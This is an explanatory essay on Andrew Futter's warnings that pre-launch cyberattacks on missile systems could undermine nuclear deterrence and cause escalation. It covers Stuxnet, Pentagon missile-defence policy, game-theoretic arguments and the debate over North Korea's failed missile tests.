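# Andrew Futter's warnings about "left of launch" cyberattacks on nuclear and missile programmes

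## What does "left of launch" mean, and what came before it?

"Left of launch" is an American military term for stopping a missile before it takes off. The name refers to a timeline running from left to right with the launch in the middle, as the Washington Free Beacon explained in *Pentagon Developing Pre-Launch Cyber Attacks on Missiles*. An interceptor that hits a warhead in flight works to the right of the launch. Bombing the launcher, jamming its communications and planting malware in its computers are to the left. Bombs and interceptors are kinetic weapons, meaning they destroy by impact or explosion, while jamming and malware are non-kinetic.

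Armed forces were trying to stop missiles before launch long before the phrase existed. Allied forces in the Second World War destroyed German V-1 flying bombs on their launchers in Belgium. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition hunted for Iraq's Scud missiles on the ground but had difficulty, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. In the 2010s, American officers began to talk in public about using cyberattacks for the same purpose, and in 2016 the British nuclear scholar Andrew Futter argued that the United States should not do so.

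Futter was then a senior lecturer in international politics at the University of Leicester, where he is now a professor. The Economic and Social Research Council, a British public funder, had given him £167,000 for a three-year project. The university's *Research grant for study into nuclear weapons and cyber warfare* described the project as a study of whether new cyber capabilities were weakening states' ability to use nuclear weapons and their confidence in them. Futter published two pieces in July 2016. *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, a short article in the magazine Arms Control Today, argued against the American plans. *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons*, a longer paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, covered the whole field, including espionage. His book *Hacking the Bomb* followed in April 2018.

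### The nuclear ideas behind the argument

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making clear that the attacker would suffer for it. Between nuclear-armed states, it depends on assured retaliation (which strategists also call second-strike capability), meaning each government's confidence that it could still strike back with nuclear weapons after the other side struck first. If a country has fifty missiles and expects a surprise attack to destroy forty, the remaining ten are its deterrent. Its leaders can feel fairly safe as long as they trust those ten to launch on command.

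That trust has to extend to command and control, the people, procedures and communications through which leaders order the use of nuclear weapons or withhold it. The designers of these systems must ensure that the weapons always work when the leadership wants them and never go off by accident or on anyone else's authority, but these two aims conflict. In slides that promote the book and share its title, *Hacking The Bomb*, Futter calls this balance delicate and gives it as a reason why nuclear systems will never be as secure as they could be.

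Strategic stability means that nuclear rivals have little reason to strike first or to race each other for more weapons. Crisis stability is the part of it that applies during a confrontation. A leader who is sure that the ten missiles will survive can wait to find out whether an alarm is real, but one who expects to lose them within the hour may not feel able to.

### Sabotaging a programme and disabling a missile

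Counterproliferation means active measures, from sabotage to air strikes, against another state's nuclear, chemical, biological or missile programme. The phrase "cyber counterproliferation" conflates two activities that differ in most of the ways that matter here.

One kind of "left of launch" attack slows a weapons programme in peacetime. It targets factories, laboratories and suppliers, usually in a country that has no bomb yet, and success is measured in months or years of delay. If the operation fails, the programme carries on and the saboteur can try again. The other kind disables finished missiles, or the networks that carry their launch orders, before or during a crisis. The opponent may already have nuclear weapons, and the attack has to work in the specific hours when it is needed. Good Authority's *The U.S. wants to stop North Korean missiles before they launch* makes much the same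 distinction between sabotaging a state's programme and pre-empting an imminent attack.

In *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems*, Lewis and Unal (2019) illustrate the crisis version with the confrontation that followed Iran's downing of an American drone. President Trump called off a missile strike, and it then emerged that the United States had mounted cyberattacks on Iranian weapons systems to keep Iran from firing at American assets in the region. The reported sabotage of North Korean missile tests doesn't fit neatly into either activity, because the missiles were finished weapons but were being tested rather than used in an attack.

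Futter's Arms Control Today article is about disabling finished missiles, but most of the published history is about sabotaging programmes. The two should be distinguished when one is used as evidence about the other.

### Sabotage before Stuxnet

The earliest case that Futter counts as cyber-sabotage dates from the 1980s. In an operation known as the Farewell Dossier, the CIA fed the Soviet Union defective computer chips, doctored software and flawed aerospace drawings. Gus Weiss, who described the operation in a CIA journal in 1996, wrote that some of the chips ended up in Soviet military equipment. The extent of the damage is disputed. Thomas Reed, a former Secretary of the US Air Force, later claimed that the operation caused a huge explosion on a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, but a KGB veteran denied this in the Moscow Times in 2004. One former senior official told Futter that Western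 computer attacks on Soviet strategic systems were already widespread in that decade, and that many of those systems could have been compromised if the order had come. If this single unnamed source is right, preparations for disabling an opponent's finished weapons are about as old as programme sabotage.

Iran's nuclear programme was the target of a longer sabotage campaign, much of which didn't involve computers. In the 1990s the United States and Israel altered vacuum pumps that Iran was buying so that they would break down, according to the journalist David Sanger, whose account Futter follows. In 2012 the Iranian lawmaker Alaeddin Boroujerdi accused the German company Siemens of hiding tiny explosives in equipment for the programme, and in 2014 Iran's foreign minister, Mohammed Javad Zarif, accused the West of tampering with cooling components for the reactor at Arak. Such sabotage can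 be effective even when it is discovered, because a government that finds one doctored part has to wonder about all the others. The journalist Eli Lake, whom Futter quotes, saw its specific benefit as making buyers wary of the black market.

In 2007, hacking supported an Israeli air raid on Syria. The year before, Israel's secret service, Mossad, had planted spying software on a senior Syrian official's computer and learned the extent of a suspected nuclear programme. Israeli jets then bombed a suspected reactor at al-Kibar. Syrian air defences failed to detect the jets, which were non-stealth F-15s and F-16s, reportedly because an Israeli computer program had taken control of what the radar network showed its operators. Futter calls this "alleged" and notes that outsiders have not established how the program worked. Although bombs did the damage, this case comes closest of all the older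 ones to the worry about finished missiles, because a warning system reportedly failed when its owner needed it.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine), came to light in June 2010. Its likely target was the uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran. Enrichment plants use centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the isotope uranium-235. Low-enriched uranium fuels power stations, and highly enriched uranium can go into a bomb. Natanz had 4,000 to 5,000 centrifuges in operation, most of them making low-enriched uranium, according to Farwell and Rohozinski (2011), in *Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War*. Some early press reports named the Bushehr power reactor as a target instead, but Farwell and Rohozinski thought that improbable because the plutonium from such a reactor suits weapons poorly.

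They wrote within months of the discovery and found no proof of who was behind it. Today it is usually attributed to the United States and Israel, in a joint operation code-named Olympic Games. That attribution relies heavily on Sanger's reporting, which drew on people involved. Reviews of his later book in The Washington Times (2018) and in the Diplomatic Courier's *Book Review* present joint authorship as fact.

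Olympic Games took years to prepare. It began mainly as an intelligence operation, and the attackers needed a detailed map of the plant's systems before they could attack them. Natanz had no connection to the internet, so somebody had to carry the worm inside, probably an employee who didn't know they were doing it. Futter, citing an interview with the journalist Kim Zetter, adds that the worm had at least two versions and perhaps more. The damage was meant to look like ordinary failure. One of the architects told Sanger that the Iranians were supposed to blame "bad parts, or bad engineering, or just incompetence".

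The number of working centrifuges at Natanz fell by 23 per cent between mid-2009 and mid-2010, and Farwell and Rohozinski say only that Stuxnet may have been the cause. By their count of the machines in operation, that is a fall of roughly a thousand centrifuges. David Albright and two colleagues at the Institute for Science and International Security used the same figure in the title of a December 2010 report, which they phrased as a question. The centrifuges that stopped were not necessarily wrecked, however, since Iran may have switched some off for its own reasons. International inspectors also reported that Iran stopped feeding uranium into the Natanz machines for a week in late November 2010, which might point to a serious breakdown. Iran's communications minister at first called the damage "not serious", but President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad later conceded a setback affecting a "limited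 number of centrifuges".

The length of the delay Stuxnet caused is less certain than the number of machines Iran lost. Stanford FSI's *Scholars examine cyber warfare in new book* states without qualification that Stuxnet slowed Iran's attempt to build a weapon. Futter says it delayed Iran, "albeit perhaps only temporarily", and gives no figure.

Stuxnet also spread well beyond Natanz. By early 2011 it had infected more than 60,000 computers, over half of them in Iran and the rest in countries including India, Indonesia, China, Germany, Britain and the United States. Siemens, which made the industrial control equipment involved, acknowledged that the worm had hit 14 industrial plants inside and outside Iran. It killed nobody. Security specialists around the world analysed it within months, and Iran used their work. The code was programmed to expire in June 2012.

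Experts disagreed from the start about how remarkable Stuxnet was. A researcher at the security company Symantec said the firm had "never seen anything like this before". Farwell and Rohozinski thought its sophistication was overrated and described it as a patchwork of techniques already common among cyber-criminals. If they are right, imitation is a greater worry, because those techniques can be bought.

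Futter's Arms Control Today article never mentions Stuxnet, which is a little surprising, though the article is about missiles and Stuxnet didn't disable any. He does discuss it in the RUSI paper, where he calls it a "quantum leap" in cyber capabilities and, as of 2016, the only publicly known cyberattack to have directly damaged a nuclear facility. He still judges the direct threat of cyber-sabotage to nuclear forces to be limited. His 2018 book, *Hacking the Bomb*, covers both subjects. Its publisher presents it as a case for restraint and against setting a norm of "hacking the bomb", meaning a shared sense that such attacks are acceptable. Arms Control Today's *December 2018 Books of Note* (2018) lists the danger of that norm as one of the book's two main points. In slides promoting the book, Futter calls Stuxnet the best example of the norm taking shape and treats the left-of-launch plans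 as part of the same trend. He therefore uses Stuxnet as evidence of what governments are becoming willing to do, but it is much weaker evidence of how an attack on a finished missile would go.

### Why the Pentagon wanted it

The American case for acting left of launch began with the cost of missile defence. Interceptors are expensive, the missiles they have to stop may be cheap, and the attacker can keep building more. The Pentagon spent about $105 billion on ballistic missile defence between fiscal years 2002 and 2014, according to figures from Congress's auditors cited in *Missile Defense Cost Rises Amid Concerns* (Reif, 2015). In November 2014 the heads of the Navy and the Army, Admiral Jonathan Greenert and General Raymond Odierno, wrote to Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel that the missile defence strategy was "unsustainable". They asked for a "holistic approach" that put more weight on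 stopping missiles before launch, and the means they had in mind included cyber and electronic weapons. Hagel replied that the strategy was sound but ordered a review.

Other commanders were blunter. Admiral Bill Gortney, who was responsible for defending North America, told Congress in March 2015 that the country was on the "wrong side of the cost curve". By August, he was calling the current approach unaffordable and saying "it will not work" (Breaking Defense, *DepSecDef Explores New Missile Defense Approach*, 2015). A month later, Lieutenant General David Mann, the Army's senior missile defender, said that at least 22 countries now had ballistic missiles and that there would never be enough interceptors for all of them. Mann also said, in Breaking Defense's *Joint Staff Studies New Options For Missile Defense*, that officials had become far more willing to discuss left-of-launch options,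 and confirmed that usable cyber and jamming capabilities already existed. These were so secret that even telling the regional commanders what was available had become a problem.

The resulting idea, called full-spectrum missile defence, was to keep the interceptors and add ways to attack missiles before launch. Few of its supporters thought that hacking could replace interceptors. Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, then the second most senior officer in the US armed forces, warned that it would not always be possible to hit a missile on the ground. Military doctrine from 2012 held that the best missile defence was to destroy missiles before launch, but Thomas Karako, a missile-defence analyst at CSIS, called this a possible oversimplification in a collection of essays by Karako, Payne and colleagues. Karako also questioned whether the approach would save money, since finding and disabling missiles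 in advance takes intelligence, surveillance and strike forces, and nobody had shown that these would cost less than more interceptors. Riki Ellison of the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, which lobbies for missile defence, argued that relying on left of launch against a nuclear-armed state such as North Korea would mean striking first, and doubted that this would make any region more stable.

The official statement that Futter quotes is from Brian McKeon, the Pentagon's second-ranking policy official, who testified to a Senate subcommittee on 13 April 2016. In his written testimony, *Statement of Brian P. McKeon* (2016), he said the United States had 30 interceptors guarding its own territory against North Korean missiles and possible future Iranian ones, with 14 more due by the end of 2017. He conceded that the Pentagon could not buy enough interceptors to protect American forces and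 allies abroad throughout a regional conflict. The next day, in a hearing that the House Armed Services Committee published as *The Missile Defeat Posture and Strategy of the United States* (2017), the head of the Missile Defense Agency said the Army wanted nine batteries of THAAD, a system that shoots down missiles late in their flight, but he was building seven. McKeon told the senators that left-of-launch capabilities would give leaders additional tools and "reduce the burden" on the interceptors.

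McKeon's written statement does not contain the word "cyber". The link to hacking comes from the 2014 memo, Mann's remarks and press reports of what officials told Congress that week. Futter reads the testimony alongside that wider discussion, which is fair, but it means the policy he opposed was still mostly a general aim, with the details classified. He accepted that the planners almost certainly had limited threats from "rogue actors" in mind, but objected that Russia and China would have no good way of knowing that.

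## How, in Futter's account, could hacking missiles before launch lead to nuclear escalation?

Futter argues that an attacker who wants to disable a missile before launch has to get into the other side's systems beforehand. Nobody outside can see or count what the attacker has put there, so even governments that were never the target have to wonder whether their own weapons would work. In a confrontation, leaders with that doubt may act sooner and on worse information. Futter has much less evidence for these predictions about how leaders would behave than for the earlier steps of his argument, which are mostly technical and hard to dispute.

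### How hacking differs from interception

Interceptors target missiles after launch, whereas a "left of launch" cyberattack has to come before it. Futter expects that such an attack would almost certainly depend on having penetrated the opponent's networks even earlier. A government that wants this option for a future emergency therefore has to break into another country's military systems in peacetime. He concludes that the policy changes missile defence from protection into pre-emption, meaning action against an attack that hasn't happened yet.

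Foreign governments can count interceptors, watch them and perhaps find ways round them, and the cost of interceptors limits how many anyone can build, but none of this is true of malware. In a 2018 piece for the Oxford Research Group, a British security think tank, Futter added that an interceptor can only reach targets within a certain area, whereas a government could use its cyber capabilities against anyone at any time. That overstates the threat by his own account, since he says in his slides on the book that sophisticated cyberattacks have to be specialised and need prior knowledge of the target. Code written for North Korean missiles would probably do nothing to Russian ones. But the Russians can't inspect the code to find out, and the Americans can't show it to them because, as Futter also notes, such capabilities lose their value once revealed.

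Futter also worries that once the United States has adopted cyberattacks as a form of missile defence, other states will probably develop their own, and non-state groups might too.

### Why the doubt reaches Russia and China

Futter accepts that, at least in 2016, America's few dozen interceptors didn't seriously threaten Russia or China, because either could fire more missiles than the interceptors could stop. He worries more about hacking. The worst case he cites comes from Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. In Libicki's scenario, one state breaks into another's nuclear command and control, makes its weapons unusable and uses the temporary nuclear monopoly to coerce the other state.

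Futter thinks it highly unlikely that the United States could or would use such hacking to prepare a disarming first strike. His argument holds as long as planners in Moscow and Beijing can't dismiss the possibility, and American officials have sometimes made it harder to dismiss. General James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, described a global strike mission that could reach anywhere on earth in about an hour, or in 300 milliseconds by cyberattack.

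In his RUSI paper, Futter calls the result a "cyber-nuclear security dilemma". One government takes a step it regards as defensive, another can't tell it from preparation for an attack and reacts, and both end up less safe.

A made-up example, not from Futter, shows why a hidden flaw threatens a deterrent in a way that interceptors don't. Suppose a country expects twelve of its missiles to survive a first strike, and the attacker's interceptors have an independent one-half chance of stopping each one. The chance that they stop all twelve is (1/2)¹², or about 0.02%. If there is instead a 30% chance that all twelve share a hidden flaw that disables them, the chance that none gets through is 30%. With both the possible flaw and the interceptors, it is still about 30%.

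| Threat | Surviving missiles | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors | 12 | 6 | 0.02% |
| One shared flaw | 12 | 8.4 | 30% |
| Interceptors | 24 | 12 | 0.000006% |
| One shared flaw | 24 | 16.8 | 30% |
| A separate possible flaw in each of two missile types | 6 of each type | 8.4 | 9% |

On average, more missiles get through with the flaw than with the interceptors. But deterrence depends on the attacker being sure that some will arrive, and by that measure the flaw is more than a thousand times worse. Building more missiles of the same type works very well against interceptors but doesn't help against a shared flaw. Building different types with different software does help against such a flaw.

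The 30% figure is arbitrary, and a real flaw might disable only some of the missiles. The figure is best read as how likely a leader thinks it is that the missiles have been compromised. That suspicion can lead to escalation even if nobody has hacked them, and it is hard to reduce because no inspection can prove that a complex system contains no hidden code.

A single fault can affect many weapons at once, which is the key assumption in the example. Futter recounts that in October 2010 the US Air Force lost contact with 50 intercontinental missiles in Wyoming because of one dislodged circuit card. The missiles were not broken, and the fault was accidental, so the incident gives little indication of how easily a hacker could cause such a failure.

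### Why China is more exposed than Russia

China had a much smaller and less sophisticated arsenal than Russia when Futter was writing. According to Futter, Chinese planners already feared that the United States might strike first with conventional precision missiles and use interceptors to stop whatever survived. Hacking would give them another reason to doubt that their surviving missiles would work. Futter thought this could lead Beijing to reconsider its promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and to build more weapons of more kinds. In the example, more missiles would help overcome interceptors, and more kinds would limit how many shared the same flaw.

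China's command systems pose a separate risk. If the same networks carry orders to both nuclear and conventional forces, an American cyberattack meant to shut down conventional missiles could also cut off nuclear ones. Chinese commanders would see their nuclear communications failing and could not quickly tell whether the Americans had intended it. The danger would remain even if the United States chose not to hack nuclear missiles.

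Futter's own work offers little evidence that China shares its systems in this way. The 2016 article calls the sharing "rumored" and cites one 2009 article, by Joshua Pollack in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Two years later, in an interview with Dunn (2018), *Can nuclear weapons be hacked?*, Futter said without qualification that China had linked the support systems for its conventional and nuclear weapons. The United States may have the same weakness, since the RUSI paper expected American modernisation to produce some sharing too. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, the introduction to a scholarly roundtable, describes a dispute among scholars over whether such entanglement makes crises more dangerous or gives both sides a reason for caution. Futter firmly believes it makes them more dangerous, and his book, as Arms Control Today noted, closes with three principles, that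 nuclear systems should be simple, secure and separate.

Russia has far more weapons, but it keeps hundreds of missiles on high alert, ready to fire within minutes, and in 2016 its early-warning system was in poor condition. Futter expected fear of hacking to give Moscow more reason to modernise its forces and keep them on alert, and less reason to agree to further cuts.

The country under most pressure may not be an American rival. In an interview for *Cyber Threats to Nuclear Weapons*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group, Futter said that South Asia was perhaps the greatest worry. India and Pakistan are so close together that a missile fired by one would give the other very little warning. He said that even a denial-of-service attack, which floods a network with traffic until it stops responding, could quickly escalate a crisis between them.

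### What could go wrong in a crisis

Futter thinks most cyber operations, even those against nuclear systems, are manageable in calm periods. In his RUSI paper, he builds on a list by the political scientist Stephen Cimbala to describe the dangers in a crisis, and he gives a shorter version in a paper for the Valdai Club, a Russian discussion forum (Futter (2016), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Cyber Age*).

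Hackers could cut the communications leaders use to control their forces, or flood those communications until nobody can tell what is happening. The security writers Peter Singer and Allan Friedman, whom Futter quotes, think that a small share of successful attacks would be enough to make commanders doubt all the information from their computers.

Missing information also adds to time pressure. Cimbala gives the example of a government that sees "a sudden burst of holes" in its warning and response systems. Its leaders could wait, absorb any attack and then retaliate, but they might strike first instead. Futter asked many of the people he interviewed for *Hacking the Bomb* whether President Kennedy would have had as much time if the Cuban Missile Crisis had happened today. He told Dunn that the broad view was that there would be less time between discovering a threat and having to decide.

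Cyberattacks could also muddle signals between the two sides. Strategists often picture a crisis as a ladder from threats through conventional fighting to nuclear use, and governments try to show which rung they mean to stop on. A missile fired at an empty airfield is fairly easy to interpret, but a radar that suddenly goes blank could be a limited warning, the start of an invasion or a fault. Futter worries that leaders who fear losing their weapons will stop looking for alternatives to military action, and that the rungs between conventional and nuclear war will become hard to tell apart. A former senior British official told him that signalling intentions clearly could be among the biggest problems that cyber operations create for nuclear crises.

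An attacker could also cause a false warning by feeding invented data to an early-warning system, and a third party could do so while posing as one of the two opponents. Accidents have caused false warnings before. In 1979 a technician at the American air defence headquarters loaded a training tape that simulated a Soviet attack, and nuclear missiles across the United States went on alert. In June 1980 a faulty processor there twice produced signs of a massive strike. People found the mistake each time, but someone who already suspected hackers in the system might take longer to find it, or might mistake a real attack for a false one.

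The last item in the RUSI list is the fear of strategic surprise, in which a cyberattack is only the start of something larger. Spies and saboteurs use much the same methods to enter a network, so a government that finds an intruder in its nuclear systems can't easily tell which it has found. Futter thinks the discovery could provoke a "knee-jerk" response, a diplomatic crisis and perhaps pressure for military action. Left-of-launch attacks depend on getting in early, so a government that adopts them runs a constant risk of discovery.

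### "Use them or lose them"

Several of these mechanisms lead to what strategists call the "use them or lose them" problem, in which leaders who expect to lose the ability to fire have a reason to fire while they still can. In the 2016 article, Futter writes that the pressure could grow if commanders wrongly thought they were under attack, suspected that someone had compromised their weapons or soon would, or worried that a hacker was about to cause a launch.

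A leader who thinks the missiles will work now but may not work in an hour has a reason to fire, while one who thinks they may already be broken has a reason to hold back, because a failed first strike invites the retaliation it was meant to prevent. Futter does not distinguish between these fears. His argument is strongest when a leader sees systems failing one after another, as in Cimbala's example, and weaker when the leader has only a general suspicion that something is wrong.

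If doubts of this kind became permanent on all sides, the result might be mutually unassured destruction, in which states no longer feel certain that they can retaliate. The term comes from Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, and plays on "mutually assured destruction", the Cold War condition in which each side knew that the other could retaliate. Futter says only that it is "not inconceivable" that a transition to mutually unassured destruction could be starting.

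The RUSI paper cites a 2013 Israeli war game to show how fast events might move. In the game, a regional conflict that involved cyberattacks escalated until the United States and Russia were on the brink of war. This supports the point that cyber incidents can escalate, but it is only one game, and Futter doesn't report that anybody in it attacked nuclear systems. Lieutenant General Rajeev Sabherwal of the Indian Army made a related criticism in a review of Futter's book. He thought Futter had assumed how some states would respond to cyber operations, and that researchers could check these assumptions with case studies or war games.

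### Disabling attacks and enabling attacks

The attacks described so far stop weapons from working, and Futter calls them disabling attacks. Enabling attacks help to cause a launch or explosion, for example by sending false orders or making a warning system report an attack. Nuclear command and control has two conflicting aims, which Futter, borrowing a term from the scholar Peter Feaver, calls the "always/never dilemma". Weapons must always work when ordered, which disabling attacks threaten, but must never be used by accident or without authorisation, which enabling attacks threaten.

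Futter expects that a government would usually want to stop an enemy's weapons and would have little reason to set them off, whereas terrorists might want to do so. He told NTI that a hacker could perhaps cause a launch but that it was "very, very unlikely", and that terrorists would find it easier to deceive or provoke a government into launching.

Missiles that can launch within minutes are less likely to be disabled before use, but their crews have less time to notice that an order or a warning is false. Extra checks help catch false orders but may delay real ones. Futter believes that the United States and Russia, and China to a lesser extent, put readiness first. American plans to disable missiles would strengthen that preference, so a policy aimed at North Korea could make it easier for terrorists to exploit Russian missiles.

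This argument has many steps, and the last is the weakest. Futter's example is the 2010 incident in Wyoming. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who campaigned for nuclear disarmament, thought it at least possible that outsiders could have exploited the loss of contact to cause a launch, though nobody is known to have tried.

### The risk to American weapons

Futter also appeals to American self-interest. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that US nuclear weapons might be vulnerable to cyberattack. Two years later a reporter asked Cartwright whether hackers had penetrated the nuclear command system. He said he didn't know but thought it reasonable to assume that they could. Futter also cites the discovery in the 1990s of a hidden way into the naval broadcast system that transmits launch orders.

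The system was partly protected by its age, because some components were too old for modern hacking techniques to work on them. The Pentagon planned to replace them with what it called "internet like networks". Futter told Dunn that the enthusiasm for this "sends shivers up my spine".

Much of this vulnerability would exist whatever the Pentagon decided about left of launch. But Futter thinks that if the United States attacks other countries' missile systems, or is merely seen to plan such attacks, other governments can treat the practice as normal and prepare to do the same. He sees Stuxnet as an earlier step towards such a norm. The United States was ahead in 2016, but Futter doubted that it would stay ahead, and its own large nuclear force could be attacked too. He wanted it to renounce or at least limit such attacks and to seek an agreement with other nuclear powers.

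### How much Futter claims

In the RUSI paper, Futter writes that cyber threats complicate the old difficulties of nuclear command and strategy "rather than fundamentally transforming them", and his slides on his book *Hacking the Bomb* repeat the point. He considers talk of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" probably overhyped. Most attacks on nuclear-related systems are espionage, sabotage is rarer and more worrying, and a launch caused by hackers is the least likely outcome. He hopes that no rational government would try to disable another's nuclear forces unless its situation were already dire. By 2018 he saw "some logic" in seeking ways to stop nuclear threats from Iran and North Korea before they fully materialised, but he still thought the dangers were greater.

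Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Book Review of "Hacking the Bomb"*, observed that Futter often cannot verify his arguments because both nuclear control systems and national cyber capabilities are classified. His interviews only partly fill the gap. He told NTI he was surprised by the "overwhelming confidence" of officials he interviewed in several countries that nobody could hack their systems. If they meant it, they did not yet have the doubt on which the escalation argument depends. They may also have been telling an outsider what officials responsible for a deterrent have to say.

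## How strong are the objections and the evidence?

Supporters of left-of-launch attacks can accept that they are risky and still argue that every alternative is worse. The New York Times' *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* (2017) described the options the Trump administration had in early 2017. It could negotiate a freeze, but North Korea would keep the weapons it already had. It could bomb the launch sites, but had little chance of hitting all of them. The interceptors protecting American territory had failed in 56% of their flight tests, even under near-perfect conditions. Advocates of sabotage argued that the United States had no real alternative, since it had already failed to stop North Korea from learning how to build a bomb.

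### The case for hacking missiles

Sabotage is less violent than bombing. 38 North's *How to Hack and Not Hack a Missile* (2017) explains that cyberattacks are appealing because they leave no "politically embarrassing dead bodies", carry little risk and are easy to deny. Futter replies that a victim who can't tell a spy from a saboteur may not see the attack as mild. Deniability could make this worse, because an attacker who denies the attack can't explain that it meant only limited harm.

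Sabotage might also give diplomacy more time. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, said that disrupting North Korea's tests would be "a pretty effective way of stopping their ICBM program", meaning its intercontinental missiles. Advocates told the Times that the attacks had already delayed a North Korean nuclear threat to American cities by several years, while 38 North expected a delay of a few years at most. Futter accepts that sabotage can cause delay, perhaps only a temporary one, but thinks it also leads other governments to see such attacks as acceptable.

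If deterrence has failed and missiles are about to be launched, hacking them could save many lives. The political scientists Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) warn against such attacks in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, but even they call them "terrifically attractive" for limiting damage, especially against a country with few missiles. Futter answers that the attacker has to break in long before the emergency, so the policy creates dangers in peacetime even if the emergency never comes.

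Whether the lives saved outweigh those dangers depends on how much hacking would reduce the deaths in a nuclear war and how much it would raise the chance of one, and nobody knows either number. If hacking would halve the deaths, it saves lives on average as long as it less than doubles the chance of war. If it would prevent nine deaths in ten, the chance of war could rise almost tenfold before the policy led to more deaths than it prevented. This calculation is fairly favourable to hacking when the target is North Korea, but much less so when Russia is included. Hacking would probably do little to reduce the deaths from such a large arsenal, so even a small increase in the chance of war would outweigh the benefit.

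### Why a secret advantage is dangerous

Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argue that a government can show off its nuclear missiles without weakening them much, because the other side has no good defence, and that this openness helps both sides agree on how terrible a war would be. A cyberattack, however, usually works only while the victim doesn't know about it. An attacker who reveals enough to make a threat believable also reveals enough for the victim to fix the flaw the attack relies on. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

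Secretly hacking a launch system could cause a war, as in this example with invented numbers. Two nuclear-armed states are in a dispute over something the stronger one values at 10, and the stronger state would lose 1,000 in a nuclear strike. The weaker state thinks its missiles have a 90% chance of working. It expects the stronger state to back down rather than face an average loss of 900, so it refuses to give way. But the stronger state has secretly broken into the launch system and puts the chance at 0.5%. Its average loss is only 5, less than the 10 at stake, so it also refuses. Each is acting sensibly on what it believes. The stronger state could prove what it has done, but then the weaker one would fix the flaw and the chance would go back to 90%.

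Gartzke and Lindsay set out in a table what they expect to happen in a confrontation, depending on whether an attacker has actually got in, whether the target notices anything, and whether it can fix the problem. The table includes false alarms because the target may wrongly believe an attacker has got in.

| | Nobody has broken in | An attacker has broken in |
|---|---|---|
| Target notices nothing | Deterrence works | War is most likely |
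| Target notices something but can't fix it | The other side can bluff, or the target may fire first | The attacker can coerce, or the target may fire first |
| Target notices something and fixes it | Hostility grows | Hostility grows |

Futter worries mostly about leaders who suspect that their weapons won't work, while Gartzke and Lindsay worry more about leaders who have no such suspicion. They accept that a government that discovers an intrusion might fire before it loses its weapons, but it might also make concessions because it has learned that it is weaker than it thought. They think the most dangerous pairing is a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea. They think that the overall risk of nuclear war is tiny and that hacking raises it slightly, which matters because the consequences would be so large.

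In a 2017 article for Good Authority, the same two scholars saw "some logic" in using cyberattacks to slow the growth of North Korea's arsenal, but more danger in using them to stop an actual attack. Their model suggests this is because a hidden flaw in a missile that North Korea is relying on during a standoff gives it false confidence. Sabotaging a test need not do so, because both governments can see that the missile failed. They add that a state that discovers the sabotage might redouble its efforts, reasoning that its enemy must fear it will succeed.

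However, the distinction between slowing a programme and pre-empting an attack does not always hold. According to 38 North, the ideal result for a saboteur would be missiles that seemed to pass every test and then failed in use. That would be sabotage of a programme, but it would put North Korea in the most dangerous cell of the table.

### North Korea's failed tests

The New York Times reported in March 2017 that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile programme. The aim was to ruin test launches in their opening seconds. Many missiles then exploded, veered off course or fell into the sea. The main statistical evidence was the 88% failure rate of the Musudan, an intermediate-range missile. The newspaper wrote that "by most accounts" the American programme had made the failures worse, though it acknowledged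 that some were accidents. It also concluded that the United States still could not effectively counter North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes.

Several missile analysts thought the story was wrong. The most useful reply, Jeffrey Lewis's *Is the United States Really Blowing Up North Korea's Missiles?* (2017), used a colleague's database of every launch. North Korea had fired 66 missiles since the start of 2014, and 51 of them had succeeded. Of the 15 failures, 12 involved four new systems, and five of those 12 were Musudans. The older Scud and Nodong missiles worked well. If hackers caused the failures, they had mostly spared the missiles that Lewis expected North Korea to use in a war against American forces in South Korea and Japan.

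New rockets often fail without sabotage. Nine of the first ten launches of the American Redstone failed, yet it later became known as "Old Reliable". Schiller and Hayes (2017), in *Could Cyber Attacks Defeat North Korean Missile Tests?*, also considered hacking an improbable cause of North Korea's failures. They doubted that the United States knew enough about the missiles to hack them, and some had no software to attack. The 88% figure also comes from very few launches. 38 North counted seven Musudan failures in eight tests during 2016, also 88%. It blamed Kim Jong Un for demanding immediate retests before engineers could find the cause of each failure.

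Others believed the reports. Malcolm Rifkind, a former British foreign secretary, spoke of "a very strong belief" that American hacking had made several tests fail, according to CNN's *Could the US take out North Korea's missiles before launch?* (2017). None of the experts contacted for Axios' *Experts say the U.S. could have cyber sabotaged North Korea's missile* could say for certain that it had happened. Failure rates may never settle the question, because good sabotage is meant to look like an engineering fault. The public evidence favours the sceptics, but they have shown only that the failures can be explained without hacking.

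The episode gives Futter some support even if the sabotage never worked. The Times noted reports that Kim had ordered an investigation into whether the Americans were interfering with his launches. Schiller and Hayes wondered whether somebody had leaked the story to cause paranoia and purges in the missile programme. Suspicion of sabotage could also arise in a country with a much larger arsenal. The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money recalled that Russia's Bulava, a submarine-launched missile, once failed a series of tests, apparently for domestic reasons. If Russian leaders had just read that the Americans were sabotaging missile tests, they might have been slower to blame their own factories.

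North Korea's programme continued, although Perry had hoped sabotage would stop it. The country flew an intercontinental missile for the first time in July 2017, four months after the Times article, and a larger one that November. It revealed another, the Hwasong-20, in 2025 and launched a new "hypersonic" ballistic missile in October 2026, according to Panda (2026) in *How North Korea's newest 'hypersonic' missile could foil adversary defenses*. The advocates might still be right that sabotage delayed the programme, because nobody can know when the first intercontinental missile would otherwise have flown.

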